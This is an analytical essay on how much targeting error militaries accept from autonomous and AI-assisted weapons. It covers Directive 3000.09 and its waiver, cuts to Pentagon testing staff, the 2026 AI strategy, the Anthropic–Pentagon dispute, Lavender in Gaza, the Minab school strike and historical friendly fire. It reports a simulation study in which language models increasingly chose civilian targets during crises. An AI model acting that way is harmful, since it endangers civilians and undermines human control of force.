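The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest clearly public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, they must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions and that trained operators can understand it and switch its functions off.

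"In cases of urgent military need", the directive lets any of the senior reviewers request "a Deputy Secretary of Defense waiver of the requirements in this section". It does not define urgent military need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review afterwards. A Congressional Research Service summary (2026) describes the same arrangement as of March 2026.

The waiver covers the senior review but not the separate section on testing, which requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic operational tests, whichever route a weapon takes into service. An urgent weapon therefore still formally requires testing, but the waiver removes the review in which three people would have confirmed that the testing had happened and was good enough.

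The directive also exempts some weapons from the review. One exemption covers human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. A new weapon with Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt when used against missiles, even though its computer might misclassify a jet as a missile, as Patriot's did in 2003.

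The directive sets no numerical limit on how often these weapons may attack the wrong thing. It requires officials to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The directive thus openly tolerates some error, and the firing formula supports this position, since a weapon that never fires misses every threat. The officials who review each weapon decide what level is acceptable. If a waiver cancels the review, it is hard to see who sets that level, other than the programme's own managers and the commander who wants the weapon.

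Outsiders know little about how officials have used the waiver. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense discussed a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the Deputy Secretary had waived it each time. Later Pentagon statements were vaguer. A provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration. That would fill a gap in what is known about the waiver's use, even if the details stayed classified.

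President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and required yearly reviews afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, three months after the deadline. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticised the existing directive for lacking specific protocols for testing AI. The directive does require developers to test AI components and later software changes, but it doesn't specify how to test them or how much testing is enough. The yearly reviews could add that detail, but they would also give officials regular opportunities to relax the rules. A Senate panel had also approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves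 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Fewer people to check the tests

Testing rules need staff to enforce them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to eliminate any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian workforce, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. It eliminated nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

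The losses included many of the action officers, who each follow particular weapons and judge whether their tests are adequate. Those who remain have more programmes, or programmes in kinds of warfare they do not know well, and GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Commanders cannot make an informed decision to accept a shortfall that has not been documented, so the people using or near the weapon discover it in the field.

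The office was already seeing only part of what the Pentagon builds. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 active programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to field weapons faster. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that the office had received $10.6 million in the 2024 budget year to expand this work. Many of the programmes outside that roughly 14 percent may be small or low-risk, and the armed services run their own tests, but the cuts reduced independent checking. The Patriot release request, which left out most of the human errors, shows why a service's own account may not be enough.

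Wartime losses don't explain the decision to shrink the test office. Hegseth described it as a reorganisation to remove duplication. The Navy of the 1930s had similarly tried to save money on torpedoes. There is no public evidence yet that the cuts caused a weapon to reach troops with a serious fault. Such evidence would take years to appear, and a smaller test office is less likely to produce it.

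Testing does not have to be slow, either. A December 2025 GAO report compared the Pentagon's policies with those of leading companies, which test complex products repeatedly during development. It found that adopting the companies' approach could speed up acquisition, and made 13 recommendations. So some of the supposed conflict between speed and testing comes from leaving the tests until the end, as Ding argued about Patriot.

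### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth went further with AI. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, issued a six-page strategy under his name. In it he described military AI as a race and wrote, under the heading "Speed Wins", that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and most readers will take it that way. But the surrounding sentences are about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, so he may have meant agreement between offices, or both. On the technical reading, he was comparing the harms weighed in the firing formula and claiming that going too slowly does more harm than a system that sometimes does the wrong thing. That may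 be true for software that summarises reports, but it is much less obvious for a weapon, and he did not distinguish between the two. He also gave no estimate of either risk, so it is unclear how much misbehaviour he would accept for the sake of speed.

The strategy came with deadlines. Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". Each part of the department had 30 days to choose at least three AI projects to speed up. Seven leading projects, including one on AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", had to give a first demonstration within six months and report progress monthly. He asked for metrics including deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. He did not ask for an error metric, although a careful official could count errors under mission effect.

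The 30-day deadline is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which requires further tests when a weapon's software changes. Much of the evidence about an old model no longer applies to a new one, which may make different mistakes. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model errs less than once in 1,000 decisions takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and testers would have to repeat them for each new model. Automated tests can run that many cases in a day, though the results are useful only if the cases are realistic, and exercises with soldiers can't be run that quickly. The deadline will do the least harm in office software, where most of the department's three million staff will use these models.

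Hegseth also ordered the removal of "blockers" and told officials to treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The board cannot waive the requirements that the Pentagon have an operational test office and test major weapons before full production, because those are set by federal law. Directive 3000.09 is only a policy, so the board's authority, read literally, could extend to it. But the memorandum does not mention the directive in connection with the board, and the more specific rule about the Deputy Secretary's waiver may well take precedence.

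The memorandum tells officials to eliminate blockers to "test and evaluation and certification" along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, speaking at SpaceX three days later, said barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Read literally, this means he wanted to remove obstacles to testing, which could mean more test ranges and quicker approvals. But the same sentence of the memorandum ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing requirements themselves as an obstacle. Officials could cite either the memorandum or the speech to justify skipping a test or, less easily, funding one.

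### The case for speed and the case against

The strategy's defenders first point to the harm delay can do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*). According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), he has also argued that the department used too little AI in the past. Hegseth adds in his memorandum that new models are "smarter and more robust every day", so the department should not be working with ones that are months or years old.

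If a new model makes half as many mistakes as the approved one, every month spent testing it is a month of avoidable false positives and missed threats. But general improvement is poor evidence about rare mistakes in unusual conditions. Finding out whether the new model is better at the military task therefore takes a test, though perhaps only a short one.

The strategy relies on learning from use. Hegseth called for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback "within days not years", and for projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement". The Mark 14 shows that learning from use also requires controlled trials. Submariners gave the Bureau of Ordnance plenty of feedback from December 1941 onwards, but it learned very little until Lockwood ran such trials. Field use works best for finding faults that are frequent, obvious and survivable. A crew will quickly notice that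 a planning tool invents road names. It may never notice that an identification tool labels vans as hostile slightly too often, because the people who could best correct the mistake were killed as a result of it.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded two of the Pentagon's main AI efforts, said that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen", Puresource News reported. He was responding to Trump's June memorandum, but his criticism fits the January strategy at least as well. The law firm Holland & Knight pointed to a commercial problem in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), telling clients that the new buying criteria could conflict with the safety guardrails and usage policies that AI companies normally apply.

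Pentagon officials told GAO that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO published that finding in October 2026, nine months after the strategy, but it doesn't establish that the strategy caused the lapses, since some of the projects were presumably older.

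Hegseth wrote the memorandum several weeks before the fighting with Iran began, when the United States was not losing a war. He justified wartime risk-taking by competition with rivals. A crew under missile attack has at least some evidence of how many missiles are coming, and can raise its threshold again when they stop. Competition provides no such signal, and Hegseth expected it to last "for the foreseeable future", so an exception that it justifies has no natural end.

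### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The strategy also led to a dispute about whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product. Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

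On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On weapons, he argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that using them that way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

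The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. It objected to a company having a say in military decisions. In its view, elected and appointed officials are accountable for the use of force, which the law and the department's own policies already limit, and a contractor that can forbid a lawful use might do so when the military most needs the system.

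If the Pentagon really had no plans for fully autonomous weapons based on Claude, Anthropic's ban would have barely restricted it, but would also have protected very few people. The two sides were arguing over what would happen in an emergency. Directive 3000.09 normally requires review and testing of a new autonomous weapon. Readers who trust that process will think the ban unnecessary, while those who expect officials to waive the review under pressure will think the ban matters most then. Military officials would answer that a supplier's veto could also lead to the most deaths in those circumstances.

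It is also unclear whether Anthropic or the Pentagon is better placed to judge if Claude is reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, while the Pentagon knows more about the targets, the alternatives and the consequences of waiting. Each also has an interest in its own conclusion, since a company wants to avoid blame for a massacre and an armed force wants as few restrictions as possible. Neither has published an error rate for Claude in a weapon or said what rate would be acceptable. Amodei's argument was about the models of early 2026. If reliability is the real objection, better test results should eventually remove it, which is a reason to state the required results in advance.

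The Mark 14's users complained about the weapon while its maker defended it, but here the maker warned the customer about errors. Suppliers can therefore raise or lower a customer's tolerance for errors, though a warning has much less influence on a customer who can buy a competing product. Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI service, and Hegseth had announced in January that xAI's Grok would join it.

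After the refusal, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws.

Anthropic won the first case. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California found the Pentagon's measures against the company "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She called its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order permanently blocked the measures before her, including those telling federal agencies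 to cut ties with Anthropic and contractors not to do unrelated business with it. The order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national security risk, whether the department or its contractors did the work.

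On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The full court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. Until it does, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. Both cases concern the government's power over a supplier, so neither is likely to establish how often Claude would attack the wrong target.

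## Accepted error rates in AI-assisted targeting

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has said how often an AI system could attack the wrong target and still be acceptable. According to Israeli intelligence officers, in October 2023 their army accepted an error rate of about one in ten for a program that helped choose people in Gaza to kill.

### How the army approved Lavender

Abraham (2024) interviewed six officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war for *Lavender*, an investigation by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. They described Lavender as a program that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a fighter for Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Engineers trained it on data about known members, and it gives high ratings to people with similar characteristics. Anyone rated above a chosen cut-off becomes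 a potential target, so the cut-off works much like the firing threshold in air defence.

In earlier wars, officers worked by hand to check the evidence that each such target was a senior commander, find his address and establish when he was at home. According to Guardian interviews summarised in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser approved it. This was manageable because the list contained only a few dozen names.

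On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The army then decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, regardless of rank. It had no list of junior members because it had not routinely tracked them. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender, an AI program, and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the program for general use.

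After that, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind a name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the target was a man. Another said, "Mistakes were treated statistically." At its peak, the list held 37,000 people.

The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

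The military may well be describing its directives accurately, since the officers were describing what they did rather than what the rules required. Its denial of any predictive system is harder to believe. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit had used it in 2021 and that people made the final decisions.

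*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautioned in 2024 that nobody could fully verify such reports without access to the systems. In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor presented a film that, according to +972 Magazine's *Yuval Abraham Archives*, uses the testimonies of those responsible for the killing. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. But the army does not appear to have published the sample or the criteria its checkers used, so the 10 percent figure still depends on what the officers told Abraham.

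### What one error in ten means for 37,000 people

A 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged. If the sample contained 300 names and the checkers rejected 30, the true error rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. These figures can't show how many people were wrongly killed, because it is not publicly known how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

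Later changes to the cut-off matter more than the size of the sample. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The staff could use the sample to measure the error rate only at the cut-off in use when they drew it. Suppose a strict cut-off flags 20,000 people, 5 percent of them in error, and a looser one flags 37,000, 10 percent of them in error. The extra 17,000 people then include 2,700 of the 3,700 errors, an error rate of about 16 percent. An average for the whole list hides how weak the evidence is against the people the army added last.

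B.'s account also describes lowering a threshold because of a shortage of targets. This is a poor reason, because a shortage does not make the remaining people more likely to be fighters or a missed fighter more dangerous. If the army has already attacked most of the people with high ratings, the share of fighters among those who remain is probably lower, which is a reason to demand more evidence.

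The error rate also depends on what counts as membership. Abraham reports the 90 percent as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10 percent as people outside its military wing. Being affiliated with Hamas is different from belonging to its military wing, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said that they had included employees of the Internal Security Ministry in the training data. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have marked a flagged police officer as a correct result. If, for example, 8 percent of the people on the list were police or civil defence workers whom the checkers had accepted, counting them as civilians would raise the error rate from 10 percent to 18 percent, or 6,660 people.

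The checkers sampled only people whom Lavender had flagged, so their result does not measure how many fighters it missed or what share of civilians it wrongly flagged. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 false positives would be roughly one civilian in 600. Because civilians greatly outnumber fighters, a program could be right about 99.8 percent of civilians and still produce a list on which one person in ten was flagged by mistake.

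It is also unclear whether the check was independent. Lavender sometimes flagged people who shared a name and nickname with a fighter, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Checkers who relied on the same phone records could have repeated the program's mistake and recorded it as a correct identification.

### Mistaken identity, wrong location and foreseen deaths

The sample tested only whether the people Lavender flagged were fighters. A strike can also hit the wrong location. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a flagged person seemed to have entered his family's home. But people in Gaza often lost their phones or gave them to relatives, and Abraham reports that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not there. Such a strike could have killed only civilians even if Lavender had identified the target correctly.

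Officers expect and accept some civilian deaths when they attack someone they believe to be a fighter, so these deaths are not errors in either sense. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter, when it had previously permitted none. It authorised more than 100 for a few senior commanders. Officers also preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, to save the expensive guided ones. The IDF replied that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and that its aircraft could drop the others accurately.

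The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli military order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The newspaper found that in earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk five, and rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had continued to obey the law.

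The example below shows how the three kinds of harm combine in 1,000 strikes on homes. It assumes that the flagged person is at home 80 percent of the time and that each strike kills five other residents. All the numbers are invented except the 90 percent.

| | 90% correct identification | Perfect identification |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters killed | 720 | 800 |
| Civilians killed because the army took them for fighters | 80 | 0 |
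| Strikes in which the flagged person was absent | 200 | 200 |
| Other residents killed | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the army stopped misidentifying people but carried out just as many strikes, 80 fewer targeted civilians would die, whereas halving the number of other residents it killed would mean 2,500 fewer deaths. The 10 percent error rate therefore measures only a small part of the danger to civilians. It also makes the civilian allowance looser than it appears, because an officer who accepts 20 civilian deaths to kill one fighter, but kills a fighter in only 72 percent of strikes, is accepting almost 28 per fighter killed.

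In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that in May had listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up around 17 percent of the total. The military disputed the figures, and the database would leave out any fighters Israel had not identified. Even if the percentage is roughly right, it combines all three kinds of harm, so it cannot confirm or refute Lavender's reported error rate.

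### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States used AI on a similar scale against Iran in 2026, although it mostly attacked sites rather than named people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications. Commanders can use it to list and rank targets, choose weapons and units, and draw up new lists after a strike. Maven had included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024.

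Human officers were supposed to review every target before a strike. The Pentagon has not published the error rate it accepts for this process. At 340 targets a day, a 1 percent error rate would mean three or four wrong targets a day, or about 130 over the 38 days. The White House maintained that all the targets were legitimate, but news organisations reported that civilian buildings had been destroyed.

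The deadliest known mistake happened on the first day, 28 February, when an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, while Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the total at about 180. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show the school had its own entrance by early 2016 and a play area by 2017.

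By March, a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, described the cause as a "targeting error". The school was hit because American records still treated it as part of the base, not because a missile went astray.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the strike to human error, citing former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign. The compound was probably on a target list that US Central Command had built over decades, subject to checks by military lawyers. Reviewers would normally have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If something seemed wrong, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology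 was unlikely to be the cause.

Klare's summary of the preliminary assessment agrees that the maps were out of date, but adds that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list "without adequate human supervision". Both accounts could be true. Analysts may have failed to update a record years earlier, and software may then have copied it into the list for the first day of the war. In that case, AI helped to pass on a human mistake rather than mistaking the school for a base itself.

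Evidence from July reveals more about officials' tolerance for error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. These warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development software. If the sources are right, officials knew that some of their evidence was out of date and accepted the risk, much as they would with a waiver, but apparently without the formal procedure. They also had far more time to check a fixed compound that had been on a list for years than a Patriot crew has to check a missile.

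The Pentagon gave the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had known almost immediately that something had struck the school site, yet the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The findings do not appear to be public as of early December, so no published official finding blames AI or rules it out.

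### Whether a fixed error rate can satisfy the law

The most widely used statement of the law is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. Even when the target is military, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Israel and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but both accept the duties of precaution and proportionality.

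"Feasible" generally means practical in the circumstances, including military ones. The law therefore already allows for wartime pressure, since a crew with ten seconds to decide is not expected to do as much as an analyst with a week. Legally, commanders are also judged by the information they had before the strike rather than by the result, as the IDF stressed in its reply.

Defenders of a statistical standard can point out that the law does not require certainty. Every method of identifying fighters makes some mistakes, and an army that measures its error rate knows more about the danger to civilians than one that relies on its officers' instincts. One of Abraham's sources argued that junior fighters, unlike senior commanders, were not worth an officer's time, because "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target".

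Critics answer that the duty to verify applies to each attack, so an officer who knows that nine out of ten people on a list are fighters must still open a file that might show that a particular man is not one. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations, and could lead its forces to break the law. An analysis discussed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

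Much depends on whether the army may count the length of its own target list among the circumstances that determine which checks are feasible. Working ten hours a day, 100 analysts could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in 37 days. That would have delayed strikes while Israeli troops were preparing to enter Gaza or already fighting there, and an hour may not be enough to settle a difficult case. But the army had chosen to put junior fighters on the list, and it could have attacked fewer of them or attacked them later. If a force could make checks infeasible by planning more strikes than it can check, the duty to verify would mean little. The critics' argument is stronger, at least for people asleep at home who pose no immediate threat.

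A measured error rate can still legitimately serve as a minimum standard. An army could refuse to use any program that is wrong more than, say, one time in 50, and still require an officer to examine each case. It could not lawfully skip that examination when it is feasible.

A fixed civilian allowance raises a similar problem, because how much harm is proportionate depends on the target. The IDF apparently agrees, since it says its commanders assess each strike individually and do not make such judgments "categorically". Its dispute with Abraham's sources is therefore mainly about what officers did. A limit of 20 could be lawful if it only determines when an officer must ask a superior for approval. If officers treated it as permission to kill up to 20 civilians for any junior fighter, they skipped the comparison the law requires.

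### Whether people make more mistakes

B. defended Lavender by arguing that people would have done worse. He said that everyone in his unit had lost someone on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The experiments on threat and shooting give this some support, since danger made some people quicker to shoot the wrong person. But an angry officer can also lower the program's cut-off, widen the definition of a fighter or allow more civilian deaths, and the program then applies that officer's judgment to thousands of people.

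Minab is better evidence for B.'s view, if the early accounts are right. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made that mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. People can also make mistakes when they have plenty of time. In August 2021, American personnel watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike on it killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

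Little data is available on the accuracy of AI-assisted targeting. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. These figures don't show how well the 2026 version worked in Iran, because they are old and recognising an object in an image is only one part of choosing a target.

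No published human error rate is available to compare with Lavender's 10 percent. Before the war, officers investigated a few dozen senior commanders, who were probably easier to identify than junior fighters. A fair test would give analysts and the program the same names and the same definition of a fighter, then check their results against evidence neither had used.

Even if a program is wrong less often than human officers, it could kill more civilians by mistake because it flags more people. Officers who investigated 50 people by hand with a 20 percent error rate would misidentify ten. A program with a 10 percent error rate that flagged 37,000 people would misidentify 3,700. Supporters of AI targeting can fairly reply that more correct strikes may shorten a war, but they then have to show that the additional targets were worth attacking.

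Newer AI systems may not stay as detached as B. hoped, either. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes chose civilian targets, and the average civilian harm score of their actions rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 later. The models were general-purpose and are now outdated, and the rise may partly reflect how the crises developed. But armies should test whether a model's choices change during a long conflict, instead of assuming that software without emotions will be consistent.

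Larry Lewis, a defence analyst whose work Brookings discusses, sees another advantage in machines. Because an army can accept losing a drone, it can use "tactical patience", sending the drone closer or waiting for better evidence instead of firing quickly in self-defence. This would reduce false positives at greater risk to equipment. The officers who used Lavender described the opposite priority, saying commanders shouted at them to produce more targets.

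## When wartime errors lead to stricter standards

Armed forces often become stricter after a mistake, sometimes while the fighting is still going on. The Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire during the invasion of Iraq, and the Pacific Fleet disconnected the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder midway through the Second World War. Commanders' demands for more targets fit the more familiar pattern of war loosening standards, but peacetime officials have also sometimes left a known fault alone for years.

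### Sicily and Normandy

On 11 July 1943, the day after the Allies landed in Sicily, 144 American C-47 transports left Tunisia with about 2,000 paratroops to reinforce the beachhead. Commanders had told the fleet and the troops ashore to expect them. But German bombers had attacked the beachhead a few hours earlier, and when the transports crossed the coast at 1,000 feet, one machine-gunner opened fire. Soon almost everyone on the ground was firing too, and a destroyer shot at transports that had come down in the sea. Allied gunners shot down 23 of the 144 aircraft and damaged 37, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993). They killed 141 paratroops and aircrew. Many of the surviving pilots scattered to escape the fire, so officers could organise only about 500 of the paratroops in the drop zone.

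The warning that friendly aircraft were coming should have made the gunners less ready to fire, but the recent bombing made them more ready, and they probably took the sound of other guns as confirmation that the aircraft were German. Two days later much the same thing happened in the British sector. Anti-aircraft fire from ships and the ground hit more than half the transports carrying 1,900 paratroops to the Primosole bridge, and only 300 men reached it. Commanders could not have retrained the gunners in two days, but they could perhaps have issued a stricter order.

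The Allies had eleven months after Sicily to prepare for Normandy. Shortly before the landings of June 1944, ground crews painted black and white stripes on the wings and fuselages of transports, gliders, fighters and many other aircraft. Planners kept the stripes secret until the last few days so that the Germans could not copy them. They also restricted anti-aircraft fire and sent the American transports around the far side of the Cotentin peninsula, away from most of the invasion fleet. About 800 transports carried American paratroops that night, and about 20 of them, or between 2 and 3 percent, were lost, mostly to German guns. The loss rate over Sicily had been 16 percent.

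The stripes probably helped little that night, because gunners could barely have seen them in the dark. The route and the limits on firing must have mattered more. The stricter rules were also less risky than they would have been in Sicily. By June 1944 the Allies dominated the air over the Channel, so an unidentified aircraft was probably friendly, and a gunner who held fire was less likely to let a bomber through. Despite the precautions, Allied ships fired on British supply aircraft the following night. Still, Allied commanders tightened their rules for the largest and riskiest landing of the war.

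### The bombing near Saint-Lô

Seven weeks later, American bombers killed American troops in Normandy. The plan was to blast a hole in the German lines near Saint-Lô and send the infantry through it. General Omar Bradley wanted his men within 800 yards of the bombs so that they could attack before the Germans recovered. The air commanders said 3,000 yards was the closest safe distance, and the two sides settled on 1,450. By setting that distance, they were choosing how much bombing error to accept.

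On 24 July a faulty bomb rack on one lead aircraft released its load early, and the 15 bombers following it dropped theirs too, killing 25 Americans and wounding 131. The main attack the next day killed another 111 Americans and wounded 490. Wind had blown the dust from its first bombs back towards the American lines, and later crews aimed at the dust.

General Eisenhower reportedly swore never to use heavy bombers to support ground troops again. The bombers were too useful for the ban to last, but the army kept using better marking. Before a similar attack towards the Roer river, troops laid out giant fluorescent panels, flew balloons along the front line and fired shells of red smoke straight up, and the bombing went well. A ban would have deprived the army of firepower in every later battle, while panels and balloons cost almost nothing.

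Markings worked only while the front stayed still. On 18 August, with the Germans retreating, one British division reported 40 attacks by friendly aircraft. An enemy can also exploit caution. In January 1945 German tanks timed their fire to coincide with an American barrage, so the Americans thought their own shells were falling short and stopped firing. The American division later required its gunners to finish planned barrages whatever the forward troops reported. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this looser rule might have contributed to later fratricides.

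### The 1991 share and the wars before it

Friendly fire caused 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, which shocked people because military writers had long used a figure of about 2 percent. That figure was almost certainly too low, since the Office of Technology Assessment found much higher rates in the few cases where doctors recorded the cause of each wound.

| Casualty survey | Share of deaths from friendly fire | Share of wounded |
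|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15% | 11% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 24% | – |
| Vietnam, 1967–69, four types of weapon | 10% | about 11% of all casualties |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 24% | 15% |

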